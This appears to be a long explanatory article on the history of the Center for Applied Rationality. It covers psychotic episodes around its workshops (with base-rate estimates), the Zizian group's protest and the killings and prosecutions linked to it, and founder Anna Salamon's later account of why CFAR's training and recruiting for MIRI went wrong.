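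Testimony from people who saw nothing wrong is weaker evidence than it seems, for a reason Sabien himself gave. He realised that Brent had hardly ever misbehaved in front of him. Colleagues who had seen worse did not tell Sabien because they assumed he already knew. He suspected that Brent had used him as a shield, perhaps without meaning to. Similarly, staff who disapproved of drugs or aggressive debugging may have been the last to hear about either.

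Salamon's own statements partly support the critics. She first said that Taylor's post spoke for her, then withdrew part of this when colleagues protested. She agreed that CFAR had controlled what its staff said in public far less than Leverage had. But when a colleague suggested that debugging had gone wrong for about three employees, she replied that this understated the number and seriousness of the cases. She recalled someone on the edge of the staff in CFAR's early years who had left for a mental institution. She thought that work stress and a condition the person had not told CFAR about had contributed, and possibly debugging too. She guessed that the harm per employee in those years was about a tenth of what some parts of Leverage suffered in 2018, and thought that most of CFAR's staff had suffered little or none.

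This does not contradict Tyre, who arrived later and was talking about psychosis among employees, but it suggests that working at CFAR was riskier in its early years, when the organization had the least experience.

In the comments on its September 2025 announcement, CFAR gave Salamon's later view of who had been most at risk. She said she had harmed people by trying to talk to parts of their minds that could not cope with outside pressure. Most were not guests at mainline workshops. Many badly wanted to matter to AI safety and felt that their lives would be worthless if they lost their place at CFAR or MIRI. Other people, she said, would have left a job that painful. Taylor had described much the same feeling in herself, having gradually come to believe that solving alignment was uniquely her responsibility.

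*Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an Asterisk magazine article based on interviews, traces this feeling further back, to Yudkowsky's Sequences. According to the article, the Sequences implicitly promise readers that by learning to think better they can join a small elite that shapes the future of humanity. The article also says that Yudkowsky has shown little interest in leading a cult. CFAR and MIRI offered such readers a chance to act on that promise, which helped the organizations recruit them and made it harder for them to leave.

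### Whether workshops cause psychosis

In 2025 one reader complained that CFAR was oddly incurious about why rationality training seemed to make some people psychotic. The reader argued that because such training is meant to help people tell what is real, even a few cases should have stopped everything. Salamon replied that about 1,800 people had attended an event of four and a half days or longer, and that she knew of two who had a full manic or psychotic episode during the event or shortly afterwards.

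Both had had milder episodes before. One was an early participant whose previous episode had followed his reading of the Sequences a couple of years earlier. The other came to a workshop in about 2018 and, during an exercise in doing things outside one's comfort zone, tried cannabis that another guest had supplied without the staff's knowledge. The drug seemed to set off the episode.

Whether two cases among 1,800 people, or one in 900, is high depends on how many would be expected in a similar group over the same period. *First Presentation With Psychotic Symptoms in a Population-Based Sample* (Simon et al., 2017) used the records of five American health systems to estimate that 86 per 100,000 people aged 15 to 29 develop psychotic symptoms for the first time each year. At that rate, 1,800 people would have an average of 1,800 × (30 ÷ 365) × 0.00086 = 0.13 first episodes in the 30 days from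 the start of a workshop. CFAR's two cases are about 16 times as many.

But both people had had psychiatric trouble before, and Salamon's count includes mania. In a national survey, Kathleen Merikangas and colleagues (2007) found that 1 per cent of American adults had had bipolar I disorder, the form with full mania. That would be 18 people among 1,800. If each had a manic episode every three years, an assumption made only for illustration, they would add about 0.5 expected cases in 30 days. Salamon did not define "shortly afterwards", so the table covers three periods.

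| Days from start of workshop | First psychotic episodes expected | Chance of two or more | Expected cases including repeat mania | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.06 | 0.2% | 0.29 | 3.5% |
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.7% | 0.62 | 13% |
| 90 | 0.38 | 6% | 1.86 | 56% |

Two cases within a fortnight would be surprising on either measure, but two within three months would be unremarkable if repeat episodes count. The people who came to CFAR may also have been more or less prone to psychosis than the general population. Salamon has heard that autistic people have psychotic episodes more often, and thinks autism is common among rationalists. However, people who are already ill tend not to travel to workshops. Her count leaves out cases she never heard about and episodes that began long after a workshop, so it may not include the man in Taylor's account who went to jail.

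Salamon suggested a comparison that avoids some of these problems. She knew of one manic or psychotic episode among people whom CFAR had accepted and who had committed to come but had not yet attended. These people closely resemble the guests, since nearly all of them became guests later. But with only three cases in all, the comparison can show very little. If the average wait before a workshop was as long as the period Salamon had in mind afterwards, and workshops had no effect, there would be a 50 per cent chance that at least two of the three cases came after the workshop. If the wait was twice as long, the chance would still be 26 per cent. CFAR was also more likely to hear about an episode at its own venue than about one experienced by somebody who cancelled without saying why.

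Even a clear excess of cases would not prove that the classes caused them. A workshop also involves late nights, a crowded house and sometimes a decision to change one's whole life, and people often sign up when their lives are already unsettled. In someone with a history of mania, any of this might trigger an episode that would otherwise have come later or not at all. Salamon said that organisers of meditation retreats and self-help courses had told her of similar cases. CFAR now advises people with a history of mania, hypomania (a milder form) or psychosis not to attend, or at least to ask their psychiatrist first, and asks guests not to bring cannabis or other recreational drugs.

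The reader who had started the discussion welcomed the figures and accepted that CFAR might not be especially bad. But the wider community still seemed to them to have far more cases than their childhood Mormon congregation, where they knew of one. Taylor's examples also came mostly from this wider community, and some of the people in them had worked at MIRI for years, so figures for workshop guests cannot settle her complaint.

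By Taylor's count, at least three people who had worked at MIRI, including herself, became psychotic. Suppose that 50 people worked there and that she would have learned of any episode each of them had over a ten-year period. At the rate Simon and colleagues found for young adults, the group would have had about 0.4 first episodes. Three is far more, and is more concerning than the figure for guests. But nobody has published a full count of MIRI's former employees or checked Taylor's number, and she believed that psychedelic use was common in the same circle. MIRI also looked for people with unusual minds who took frightening ideas seriously, and some of them might have fallen ill in any job.

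## The Ziz group and the press, 2019 to 2026

Others besides Taylor came to think that CFAR had gone bad. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* she mentions that she once tried to start a breakaway group, and that another had formed around Ziz LaSota, a blogger who considered CFAR corrupt. Since 2022 six people have died violently in incidents involving LaSota's associates. Journalists call the group the Zizians, a name its supposed members do not use. LaSota's lawyers deny that she and her friends are a cult.

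### The break with CFAR and MIRI

LaSota earned a degree in computer engineering in Alaska, interned at NASA, and moved to the San Francisco area hoping to join the rationalists and effective altruists. Housing there was expensive, so she and some friends decided to live on boats. They sailed an old tugboat down from Alaska, struggled to maintain it and eventually abandoned it. Some of them then moved into trailers and converted trucks on land in Vallejo owned by Curtis Lind, who had kept a boat in the same harbour.

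The group combined veganism and anarchism with LaSota's theory that the two halves of a person's brain can have different values and genders, and that either half can be good or evil. Members tried to put one half to sleep at a time, which in practice meant depriving themselves of sleep.

Salamon tried to keep LaSota out of a fellowship programme because of LaSota's beliefs and behaviour at earlier events, but a committee overruled Salamon. After more staff raised concerns, CFAR stopped inviting LaSota.

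LaSota and her associates accused CFAR and MIRI of discriminating against trans women and of ignoring animals in their plans for an AI that would be friendly to humans. They also alleged that MIRI had used donors' money to pay off a former employee who had accused its leaders of statutory rape and a cover-up. The court cases that followed were about other matters and did not test these allegations. The group also complained that CFAR had not developed any new mental techniques worth mentioning. This was closer to ordinary criticism, and Ben Pace made a milder version of it in CFAR's public question session a month after the protest.

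### The protest at Westminster Woods

On 15 November 2019 LaSota, Emma Borhanian and two others went to Westminster Woods, a retreat in Sonoma County where CFAR was holding an alumni event. They wore robes and Guy Fawkes masks and brought leaflets, and police accused them of barricading the site. An emergency call led officers to believe, wrongly, that the protesters had guns. Children were staying at the retreat for a separate event, and police responded in large numbers. After arresting all four, they mistook a maintenance worker for a fifth protester carrying a hatchet, and a SWAT team evacuated the retreat.

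The protesters accused CFAR employees of falsely reporting guns to get armed police sent after them. Taylor first heard much the same story, but by 2021 she understood that the retreat's administrators had called the SWAT team. She also said that a CFAR executive had previously called the police about the group.

The protesters sued Sonoma County in federal court, alleging wrongful arrest, excessive force, denial of medication, and mockery for being transgender. The court dismissed the case. In 2026, more than six years after the protest, one of the four pleaded no contest to misdemeanour charges, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. That person told *Rolling Stone* they had broken off contact with the others in 2022. Reporters have not linked that person to any of the murders.

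### Six deaths and the criminal cases

None of the murder cases had reached a verdict by November 2026, so much of what follows is allegation.

The first death came out of a dispute over rent. During the pandemic, members of the group allegedly stopped paying Lind, who sued them. On 15 November 2022, by his own account, several people called him over to fix a leak and attacked him, stabbing him about fifty times and blinding him in one eye. Lind, who was 80, shot two of them, killing Borhanian and wounding another of the 2019 protesters. Prosecutors charged two of the alleged attackers with Borhanian's murder, because California law can hold people responsible for murder if their crime leads to a death, even when somebody else fires the shot. The court has scheduled the trial for January 2027, after delays over whether one defendant was fit to stand trial.

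Lind would have been an important witness. On 17 January 2025 somebody stabbed him to death outside his property. Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old data scientist, with the murder and allege that he wanted to stop Lind from testifying. Snyder, who said he had once been a follower of Yudkowsky, later dictated to reporters a statement addressed to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying, "Audience should not be a reward for crime."

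Richard and Rita Zajko died of gunshot wounds at their home in Pennsylvania on 31 December 2022, their daughter Michelle's thirtieth birthday. Prosecutors charged her with their murder, conspiracy and burglary on 24 June 2026. ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) reports that she denies any involvement and has suggested in court filings that her father might have killed her mother and then himself.

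ABC News' *Woman charged in 2022 New Year's Eve murder of parents* (2026) reports that the district attorney described a circumstantial case. He said that video shows Michelle Zajko and at least one other person getting out of a car at the house, and that ballistic evidence from the scene matches shell casings in the yard of her Vermont home. He also said that investigators found notes on her phone about what had gone wrong in the killing. They have not found the gun, and he does not know who her accomplices were.

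The last two deaths happened on 20 January 2025, three days after Lind's murder, when Border Patrol agents stopped a car on a motorway in Vermont. Teresa Youngblut was driving, and Ophelia Bauckholt was her passenger. Bauckholt and one of the agents, David Maland, died in the shooting that followed. Youngblut faces four charges: one of murdering Maland, one of assaulting two other agents, and two of using a pistol in these crimes. She has pleaded not guilty to all four. Federal prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty.

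Investigators say that during the stop Youngblut got out of the car, drew a pistol and fired without warning. Her lawyer says that agents forced the two women out of the car near the end of a 36-minute stop, and that shots followed, "including by at least one Border Patrol Agent" (motion quoted in Vermont Business Magazine, *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence*, 2026). In July 2026 the lawyer asked the court to preserve the contents of officers' phones, complaining that he had received only limited evidence after eighteen months. A hearing in September, the first in over a year, dealt with what the prosecution must hand over.

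LaSota does not face a murder charge. She faked her death in a boating accident in August 2022. In January 2023, police investigating the Zajko killings found her at a Pennsylvania hotel and charged her with disorderly conduct and obstructing police. She was released on bail and missed a hearing that December. In February 2025, police in Maryland arrested her with Michelle Zajko and a third person on state charges of trespassing and illegally possessing guns and drugs.

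LaSota also faces a federal charge of possessing guns as a fugitive, which carries up to 15 years in prison, and has pleaded not guilty. In March 2026 her lawyer asked for an evaluation of whether she was fit to stand trial, partly because she had accused the judge of belonging to an organised crime ring. By 12 November the case had resumed and LaSota was going to represent herself, according to *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026).

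### How the press connected the case to rationalism

Before these deaths, journalists had mostly treated CFAR as an unusual kind of self-help. In 2016 Jennifer Kahn wrote about a CFAR workshop in *The New York Times Magazine*. She found the techniques useful for changing her own habits, but disliked the groupthink, the jargon and the lack of privacy. In 2019 the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported the arrests at Westminster Woods as a mystery.

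From January 2025 the coverage was about killings. *Reason* wrote of a "Rationalist-Linked Death Cult", while *The Wall Street Journal* emphasised that an intellectual society had expelled the group's members. *The New York Times* and *The Boston Globe* compared the group to the Manson Family, and Salamon compared its beliefs to those of a doomsday cult. In May the *Chronicle* connected the killings to earlier psychiatric crises among people worried about AI, some of which Taylor had described in 2021.

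Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, looked for causes in an August 2025 article for Asterisk. Brennan interviewed ten people connected with several troubled groups, and some who remembered the community's early years. Besides the Zizians, the groups included Leverage Research and Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp led by Brent, the man CFAR banned in 2018. Some interviewees were Brennan's former partners and friends, so they spoke frankly, but the sample was not representative.

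Brennan argues that the beliefs of these groups caused much of the harm. Rationalists admire people who act on the full implications of an idea and will break rules to reach a goal. This can work well, and Brennan notes that many rationalists took COVID-19 seriously early. But it makes a mistaken idea far more dangerous, especially if the people who hold it see few outsiders and think the fate of the world depends on them.

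In the Zizians' case, Brennan blames an obscure version of decision theory under which they should always escalate when threatened. The group drew on timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky published through MIRI in 2010 and which emphasizes that others may predict what you will do. Suppose a blackmailer demands $100 and would lose $50 by carrying out the threat. If the victim gives in with probability *p*, the blackmailer can expect to gain 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) dollars, which is positive only if *p* is above one third. A sensible blackmailer will therefore not threaten anyone known never to pay.

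That argument works only if the opponent can predict the refusal and will be deterred by it. A landlord suing for rent or an officer stopping a car probably doesn't know what decision theory the other person follows. It is also an argument for refusing to pay, not for stabbing someone. Brennan admits that any account of what happens inside the group is speculative, because the group has no former members to ask and its members tend to drop their old friends.

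The article also covers groups that went well. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, an early shared house for rationalists. The people around him helped him use his sincere belief in the cause to learn practical skills, become less depressed and reach a more stable position. Brennan thinks groups stay healthy when they do things that can visibly fail, such as writing software, and go wrong when they spend ten hours at a time discussing each other's psychology.

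CFAR worked on people's minds without ending up like Leverage. According to Brennan, this was because CFAR mostly tested new techniques on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and dropped those that did not seem to help. But Brennan also says CFAR sometimes blurred the line between developing lessons, managing staff and giving therapy, which fits what some former employees have described.

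One interviewee doubted there was anything to explain, suggesting that rape, abuse and murder happen everywhere and that rationalists may only be "more interestingly dysfunctional". Brennan takes this possibility seriously and has no figures to rule it out, since nobody has counted violent groups among, for example, people of the same age in other Californian subcultures. The Ruffian, a newsletter from outside the community, says most rationalists are appalled by the Zizians but agrees with Brennan that the case is not entirely an anomaly.

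### What the case says about CFAR

People who connect CFAR with the killings may mean that CFAR caused them, that the community around it gave the group ideas and recruits, or that its staff failed to notice a danger.

There is very little evidence that CFAR caused the violence. It had stopped inviting LaSota before the protest, and its workshops ended almost three years before the attack on Lind. Michelle Zajko began talking to LaSota only in 2022. Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so he could have found her ideas without a CFAR class.

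CFAR's defenders can also point out that hardly any of the roughly 1,900 people who have attended its longer programmes had anything to do with LaSota. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because even five people would be about a quarter of one per cent, and a far smaller share of Americans belong to a group that police associate with several killings. A better reason not to blame the training is that these people were all friends or readers of one person. They are one group rather than independent cases, and one group provides almost no evidence about how a workshop affects the people who attend it.

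The claim about ideas and recruits is much better supported. LaSota moved to California because of the movement, and the group based its doctrine partly on a theory MIRI had published. Bauckholt had won a gold medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics and worked as a trader in New York, which made her roughly the sort of guest CFAR hoped for. She became interested in the rationalists after attending a CFAR event in 2019.

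CFAR also taught people to hold conversations between their own conflicting motives. This faintly resembles LaSota's theory of two minds in one head, but some therapists use similar exercises, and the resemblance does not show that she got the idea from CFAR.

All of this could have happened even if the training changed no one. Brennan has argued elsewhere that people become rationalists less because they think well than because they distrust authority and like knowing things that others do not. If so, the community would attract some people who are open to very strange beliefs, whatever CFAR taught them. Taylor told Brennan that some people reject the experts and then turn out not to be "smart enough to form very good conclusions" on their own. A school that encourages people to think for themselves has some reason to worry about what happens to such students, even if they arrived that way.

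CFAR's record on noticing danger is mixed. Salamon saw early on that something was wrong, but the committee overruled her, a mistake similar to the one in Brent's case, where a panel also recommended leniency. CFAR did eventually exclude LaSota, and after the protest, well before the attack on Lind, an anonymous rationalist published a warning that called the group a cult. The danger people could see then was mainly to LaSota's followers. A CFAR employee later said that LaSota had sought out trans women who were "extremely vulnerable and isolated". One member killed herself in 2018, and LaSota cited the death to Salamon as proof that the sleep technique worked.

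It is hard to say what CFAR should have done with this knowledge. Keeping LaSota away protected its guests but not people she met elsewhere. Brennan advises friends of anyone in such a group to stay in touch and avoid attacking the group, because isolation makes the group's beliefs seem more plausible. An organisation that must keep its events safe cannot easily follow that advice, and after 2019 the protesters were unlikely to listen to anyone from CFAR.

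## Why the workshops stopped, and what the founder concluded

CFAR held its last regular workshops early in 2020, before the pandemic made it impossible to put nearly forty people in one house for five days. It ran four more in the autumn of 2022 and announced no others until September 2025. The pandemic explains why the workshops stopped, but not why CFAR took so long to resume them. By the time people could safely meet again, MIRI had given up the research CFAR had recruited for, and Salamon had lost faith in much of what she had been doing.

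### From sabbatical to hibernation

When somebody asked on the EA Forum what CFAR was doing without in-person workshops, CFAR replied that it was on sabbatical. *How is it going with CFAR* explains that the staff had already planned to spend a couple of months that year reading and learning. They were considering online workshops, mentoring by video call and helping other organisations, but had not decided on anything.

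MIRI had expected to run ten AIRCS workshops with CFAR in 2020, so the pandemic stopped events that both charities wanted. AIRCS would probably not have lasted much longer anyway. Salamon later explained that CFAR would not be the same kind of recruiting channel again because MIRI had discontinued the research programmes it was hiring for. Open Philanthropy had also just made its last general grant.

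CFAR told the public very little about any of this. In *What is going on with CFAR*, a question posted on Less Wrong, a reader mentioned that people had begun calling it "defunct". CFAR had not updated its website since December 2020. The reader added that if CFAR had given up, others might want to take on the work and learn from the people who had tried it.

Salamon replied in 2022, from a small experimental workshop, that CFAR was not defunct and had no secret projects. It had four core staff, all part-time and paid by the hour, compared with about eight full-time employees in 2015. Some outside instructors also taught a few hours a year. A "telos committee" (from the Greek for "purpose") now decided how to spend money. It checked whether people really wanted to do the projects they proposed, and did not require them to persuade their colleagues that the projects were good ideas. CFAR had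 dropped everything that nobody wanted to do for its own sake, including mainline workshops.

One reader objected that extremely valuable projects are often boring and often leave people feeling burnt out. The objection would be serious for a charity that knew what it needed to do, but Salamon was no longer sure what that was for CFAR, and she thought it might have had to wind down before it could build anything new. A former employee who left in early 2021 advised anyone hoping to learn to teach rationality to do so elsewhere, because CFAR was "unusually likely to be bad for you".

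In the same discussion, Salamon said that in practice she had been trying mainly to help MIRI recruit, and only secondarily to develop an art of rationality. MIRI was now hardly recruiting, so she no longer had that reason to run workshops at scale. She was willing to help if colleagues organised some, but said she lacked the drive to start them herself and, in some ways, the stomach.

### Four free workshops in the Czech Republic

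Her colleagues did organise some workshops. CFAR had taught one or two a year in the Czech Republic from 2017 to 2020, and it announced four near Prague for the autumn of 2022, with updated versions of its usual classes. *2022 Czech Workshops* (Kingsley, 2025) reports that John Steidley and Irena Kotíková organised them to overlap with a season of events that another organisation, Epistea, was running in Prague. Guests paid nothing, but CFAR has since said that the funding environment was different when it planned the workshops and that free ones would now be imprudent.

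Kingsley, who works for CFAR, calls the workshops successful and says they "kept the fire going", but gives no figures. One guest, who had understood that CFAR was holding the workshops to gather data, later asked what it had learned from them. The guest had liked the people and the atmosphere, and found it useful that everyone set aside time for problems they had been putting off. But the techniques did not seem very different from what a time-management course with group coaching might offer. The guest suspected that much of the effect came from the mood of commitment, people's expectations of themselves, the kind of person who attends, and the high fee, though the fee cannot have affected guests in Prague.

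These workshops show that CFAR could still find instructors and guests once travel was possible. But after 2022 it had no leader who wanted to run workshops regularly, more because Salamon had changed her mind than because of the virus.

### Her explanation of 2022

Salamon has said that she had "something of an existential crisis" in 2020. She read the economist Friedrich Hayek and the architect Christopher Alexander, and talked to Michael Vassar, the former head of the Singularity Institute whom Scott Alexander blamed for several psychotic episodes. CFAR acknowledges that Vassar was "quite involved" in her change of mind. She tried to explain the change in several essays in 2022, but has since said she is not satisfied with the two that deal most directly with CFAR.

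One of these, *My low-quality thoughts on why CFAR didn't get farther*, grew out of the discussion about whether CFAR was defunct. Salamon had written that CFAR ran into the same problem as nearly every self-help movement since the 1960s, and referred readers to *The Century of the Self*, a four-hour documentary. Readers asked her to say what the problem was. She said she had not researched the other movements and might be wrong about them, then wrote the essay about CFAR.

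Salamon's argument starts with how CFAR chose what to teach. The staff tried something, watched what happened and adjusted it. CFAR compares this to gradient descent, which improves a system through many small steps in whichever direction raises its score. Such a process improves only what it measures. At a workshop, the staff could see whether the guests liked a class and whether they themselves liked teaching it. She concluded that techniques survived if they pleased guests and staff, whether or not they helped anyone with a problem outside the workshop.

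The focus on AI safety was supposed to prevent this. The idea was that people who used the techniques on a hard problem they cared about would find out which ones failed. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in 2008, when he wrote that a rationalist needs something to protect. But nobody could tell soon enough whether a class had led to better work on AI safety, while the staff could quickly see whether a guest changed career or began to defer to MIRI's judgement about what to do. So the focus on AI safety mostly rewarded CFAR for influencing people.

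CFAR ran some 60 workshops in about eight years, which gave it about 60 chances to change a class and see whether participants liked the result. If it takes a year to see whether participants change careers, CFAR had seven or eight chances to learn from that, and if it takes five years to find out whether their research is any good, it had one chance.

A career change can also be a mistake. In 2025, someone who had attended a workshop about ten years earlier wrote that CFAR had finally got them to start studying how to contribute to AI capabilities, which means making AI more powerful. They now think it was bad that CFAR did this, and are not sure they have made up for it. The workshop gave them the energy to pursue a plan but not the judgement to see what was wrong with it, although CFAR's mission since 2016 had been to improve judgement.

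A technique that pleases people can still work. Trigger-action plans also survived at CFAR, and dozens of outside studies support them. Salamon's explanation implies only that CFAR could not reliably tell techniques that worked from those that only felt good. Ozy Brennan praised CFAR's hour-long tests on volunteers, which were a check on the staff's own enthusiasm, but an hour is only long enough to learn whether the volunteer thinks an exercise has helped.

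### Internal double crux and the case of Bob

Salamon's main example is internal double crux, which takes CFAR's method for two people who disagree and adapts it for one person who is torn. Staff used it, among other techniques, with people who had mixed feelings about working on AI risk.

A session takes about 90 minutes. The person picks a conflict, such as "I should work on AI risk" against "I don't want to", and gives each side a name. Speaking for one side, they explain what it cares about. They then switch sides, admit whatever seems true in what the first side said, and answer it. They keep switching, often with a facilitator asking questions, until they find a plan both sides can accept. If some reluctance remains, they are supposed to continue.

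To show what could go wrong, Salamon describes a person she calls Bob, who has burnt out while working on AI risk and has doubts about going back. He does the exercise, overrides his doubts and returns to the work, but later burns out again.

On the evening of the session, everybody would have counted it a success. Bob felt better, the facilitator had helped him with a painful problem, and the field had regained a worker. According to Salamon, this is why CFAR kept the exercise. Bob burned out again months later, somewhere else, where no instructor saw it. CFAR's one-year follow-up survey reported averages, which a few people like Bob would hardly change.

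The exercise is meant to be fair to both sides of Bob, but that is difficult in this case. One side can argue that eight billion lives are at stake, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of making the difference would save eight lives on average, more than he could expect to save by resting. The other side may have nothing to offer but tiredness and a vague sense that the research isn't making progress. That sense could be the most valuable information Bob has, since he knows the research from the inside, but he may not be able to defend it in an hour and a half. The facilitator may also want him back at work.

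Salamon later came to think that CFAR's techniques are good when a person uses them freely, but "iffy at best" for helping a colleague push harder on a project you care about. Many of the staff worked more than 60 hours a week, and she compares them to a band on tour, always travelling and having intense personal conversations while exhausted. The instructors had much the same problem as Bob, and the same tools for talking themselves out of it. She believes that many of them, and many of their working relationships, still have the scars.

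Salamon now dislikes internal double crux but still likes Focusing, an introspective technique that CFAR took from the philosopher Eugene Gendlin. A person pays attention to a vague feeling, such as a sense that an explanation is slightly wrong, and tries out words for it until some fit, without any part of them having to win an argument. Salamon says that Edward Kmett, a Haskell programmer whom MIRI hired, tried CFAR's class on using Focusing for research and made a small breakthrough on something he had been stuck on for a while. Jessica Taylor had described a similar benefit in 2017.

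These are anecdotes, and there are also some in favour of internal double crux, which had helped Scott Garrabrant with his research. The exercise may be safer when a person's two sides disagree about mathematics, because neither can cite the end of the world as a reason and a proof can later show which was right.

### Keeping criticism out

A school without good measurements can still learn from people who point out its mistakes, but Salamon has described several ways she made this harder. In her 2022 essay, she admits that she hid her ignorance to impress guests at AIRCS. Many of them were programmers and scientists who knew things she did not, and they could have taught her more if she had let them see the gaps in her knowledge. Guests who thought she knew the answers were also more likely to defer to her.

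She treated public criticism in a similar way. She wanted to claim that CFAR was run in the best or most rational way possible, according to CFAR, so whenever someone suggested an improvement, she felt she had to adopt it, refute it, or share less information next time to prevent such suggestions. Between 2014 and 2020, any serious public doubt about CFAR made her panic. She believed that many staff would lose morale if even a small, vocal minority said they were doing things wrong.

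This helps explain why outsiders learned so little about CFAR's methods in these years. When Ben Pace complained in 2019 that CFAR had stopped publishing what it discovered, Salamon replied that it already planned to share more. She did not mention her reasons for sharing less, which she may not yet have recognised.

### Narrative syncing

In *Narrative Syncing* (2022), Salamon names a kind of statement that sounds like information but serves to coordinate how a group talks and acts. A child who announces that the sand is lava is setting the rules of a game. An organiser who says "colloquium is at 3pm on Wednesdays" may be making it true by saying so. "It will probably rain tomorrow" is different, because the weather does not depend on whether anyone agrees.

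She does not object to this when everyone knows what is going on, since groups need rules and timetables. Her main example of the harm comes from AIRCS, where guests sometimes asked her which career to choose if they wanted to help with AI risk. She combines several of these guests into a character named Alec.

In one version of the conversation, she tells Alec honestly that she isn't sure, that her own picture is confused, and that no career comes with a reasonable guarantee of helping. She mentions some employers she likes but advises him to work out his own view. Alec is upset and asks why he signed up. In another version, she tells him to study machine learning or computer engineering and apply to AI safety organisations. Alec is content, but she feels vaguely dirty afterwards.

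Salamon came to think that Alec had really been asking which careers would make her, MIRI and effective altruists accept him as a committed member of the group. Her honest answer frustrated him because it did not address that question, although she plainly had a say in who belonged. With her simple answer, she had unintentionally promised him that if he followed this path, the group would accept him and share responsibility for the choice.

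People who mistake such a promise for a forecast become too confident that the career will help. The mistake also discourages others from disagreeing, because anyone who doubts that studying machine learning reduces the danger appears to be attacking the group's rules.

One reader thought this ambiguity was uncommon and not very interesting. If you ask the members of a go club how to get stronger, their advice will make you both a better player and more like them, so it hardly matters which you wanted. The example works because go players find out within an hour or two whether they have improved, and a club that gave bad advice would lose to other clubs. AI safety had no such test when CFAR was recruiting, so a group could keep giving the same career advice for a long time whether or not it was any good.

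Salamon would now tell Alec openly that the group tries not to have an official answer and wants people to form their own views. She would offer to help him look for funding and to share her own opinions, warning him that others in the field may disagree. She points out that this is still narrative syncing, since it tells Alec how "we" behave, but it is no longer presented as a fact about AI. It can still mislead him, because as long as the adviser prefers guests who think like MIRI, as Salamon says she did, guests have good reason to guess which views she wants them to form.

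In a footnote to its September 2025 announcement, CFAR summarizes what worried Salamon in 2020. She had come to think that some ways of getting large numbers of people to line up behind the same information (her example is the Democratic Party) were predictably useless in certain respects. She saw too much of the same approach in her work for CFAR and her recruiting for MIRI.

She has since used chess to explain why it matters whose judgement people act on. Players who make the moves that look best to them will see exactly where their thinking failed when they lose. Players who make a friend's moves learn less from losing, because the reasoning was the friend's. Recruits who work on a problem because MIRI considers it important are like the second group. If the work fails, they may not know which belief to change.

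### Acting as if in an emergency

Salamon says that before 2020 she was in an emergency all the time. In July 2022 she published *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, about when it makes sense to put normal life on hold. She says this depends on how long the emergency will last and how well people know what to do about it.

People working in an emergency need to know roughly when it will end, because that affects how hard they should work. Skipping a night's sleep may help to prevent a disaster five hours away, but someone with a year to prevent it will get more done by sleeping. Suppose, for illustration, that one person works 60 hours a week for a year, burns out, and then manages only 10, while a colleague works 40 hours a week throughout. After the twentieth month, the colleague will have worked more hours in total. Salamon wrote that she would not be very surprised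 if the greatest danger from AI came within a couple of years, or if it came more than thirty years later.

She puts more weight on whether people know what to do. Somebody who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage can reasonably take a dull job with long hours, because the extra money will certainly help. She believes nobody has such a reliable plan for AI. Giving up your health, friends and curiosity for one narrow task is risky when you don't know which skills will matter. She wanted people to build abilities useful in many situations, such as scientific knowledge, honesty and experience of finishing projects together.

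Salamon suggests in the essay that the few people with a better plan than most may be right to wear themselves out, though she has doubts even about them. She also thinks that fear can do some people good, as a serious illness sometimes does, by reminding them what they care about. The sign that fear is helping them is that they look after themselves and take an interest in new things, rather than living on stimulants and saying they have no time to read. Several people had told her that they had lost the ability to have serious hobbies or intellectual interests because of effective altruism or AI safety.

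One reader admitted to liking emergencies because they leave so few choices. In a fire, for example, nobody expects you to think about anything except putting it out. The reader also noticed that people who can present their cause as an emergency get a lot of attention and effort from others. Both remarks apply to CFAR, which could offer guests a clear and urgent purpose but not a reliable way to serve it.

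### Other explanations

Some other explanations are simpler than Salamon's. While she was still being vague about the documentary, a reader offered several guesses about what had gone wrong with such movements, including that whatever stops people from fulfilling their potential is extremely hard to fix by training. This fits the research on reducing bias, where most courses have had small effects. If this is right, CFAR would have learned sooner from better feedback that it was failing, but the feedback would not have made it succeed.

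The Good Judgment Project, which had good feedback on how its forecasters performed, is a partial comparison. Its training worked, as one would expect from Salamon's account, but the gains were modest compared with what CFAR's founders had hoped to achieve.

Another reader suggested that people don't want the kind of self-improvement they need. In this reader's view, people need little help to change in ways that already suit them, and a course that would really change them would put them off. This is close to Salamon's point that techniques survive because they please the students, but it is more pessimistic because it implies that any school that depends on fees will drift toward pleasing its students, even if it has nothing to do with AI.

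A commenter who might return to developing rationality training blamed neglect of the basics in the discussion of the 2025 announcement. The commenter wrote that rationalists had hoped to be faster than science but often did not meet the standards of "a reasonably healthy scientific subfield". CFAR's small trial of 2012, which it was slow to report and never repeated, is an example. On this view, CFAR could have had better feedback by doing more of the dull work that other researchers do.

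Another participant in that discussion, who had found CFAR very helpful, thought the problem was how it treated newcomers. CFAR, and perhaps Salamon in particular, had not let them help decide what the group believed about itself and its purpose, which distorted their thinking in many ways. CFAR had tried to fix these problems one at a time, but new ones kept appearing because the cause remained. Salamon largely agrees that her old workshops damaged how people think in groups. She disagrees with Sabien's harsher view that some staff did not even try to put guests' interests first, and says she and her colleagues kept to ordinary standards of honesty and care.

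Salamon also remarked that in practice she had mostly been helping MIRI recruit. If the person in charge gave most of her effort to recruiting, it is not surprising that CFAR produced recruits and made less progress on an art of rationality. She does not present this as an alternative to her other explanation, but it needs fewer assumptions. It applies best to the last few years before the pandemic, when AIRCS was growing, and less well to the time when Galef and others were working on a neutral school.

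Many people reject the idea that CFAR failed. A former staff member who had also been a participant and volunteer mentor wrote in 2025 that CFAR had given them confidence, common sense and a lasting belief that they could work on their own problems. Salamon lists among its results friendships, new businesses and alumni who learned to notice and change habits that were not working. She calls the curriculum "fairly cool" and says only that it did not improve itself to the point of giving people superpowers. Few schools would consider these results a failure, and CFAR seems to have fallen short mainly of its founders' ambitions to make people much better at thinking and thereby help save the world.

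### What the critics of 2016 had predicted

Some of Salamon's conclusions closely resemble what readers told her when CFAR adopted its focus on AI safety. The lawyer who objected at greatest length had warned of a lack of feedback, methods skewed towards AI, and students too deferential to criticise CFAR. Six years later, Salamon described versions of all three problems.

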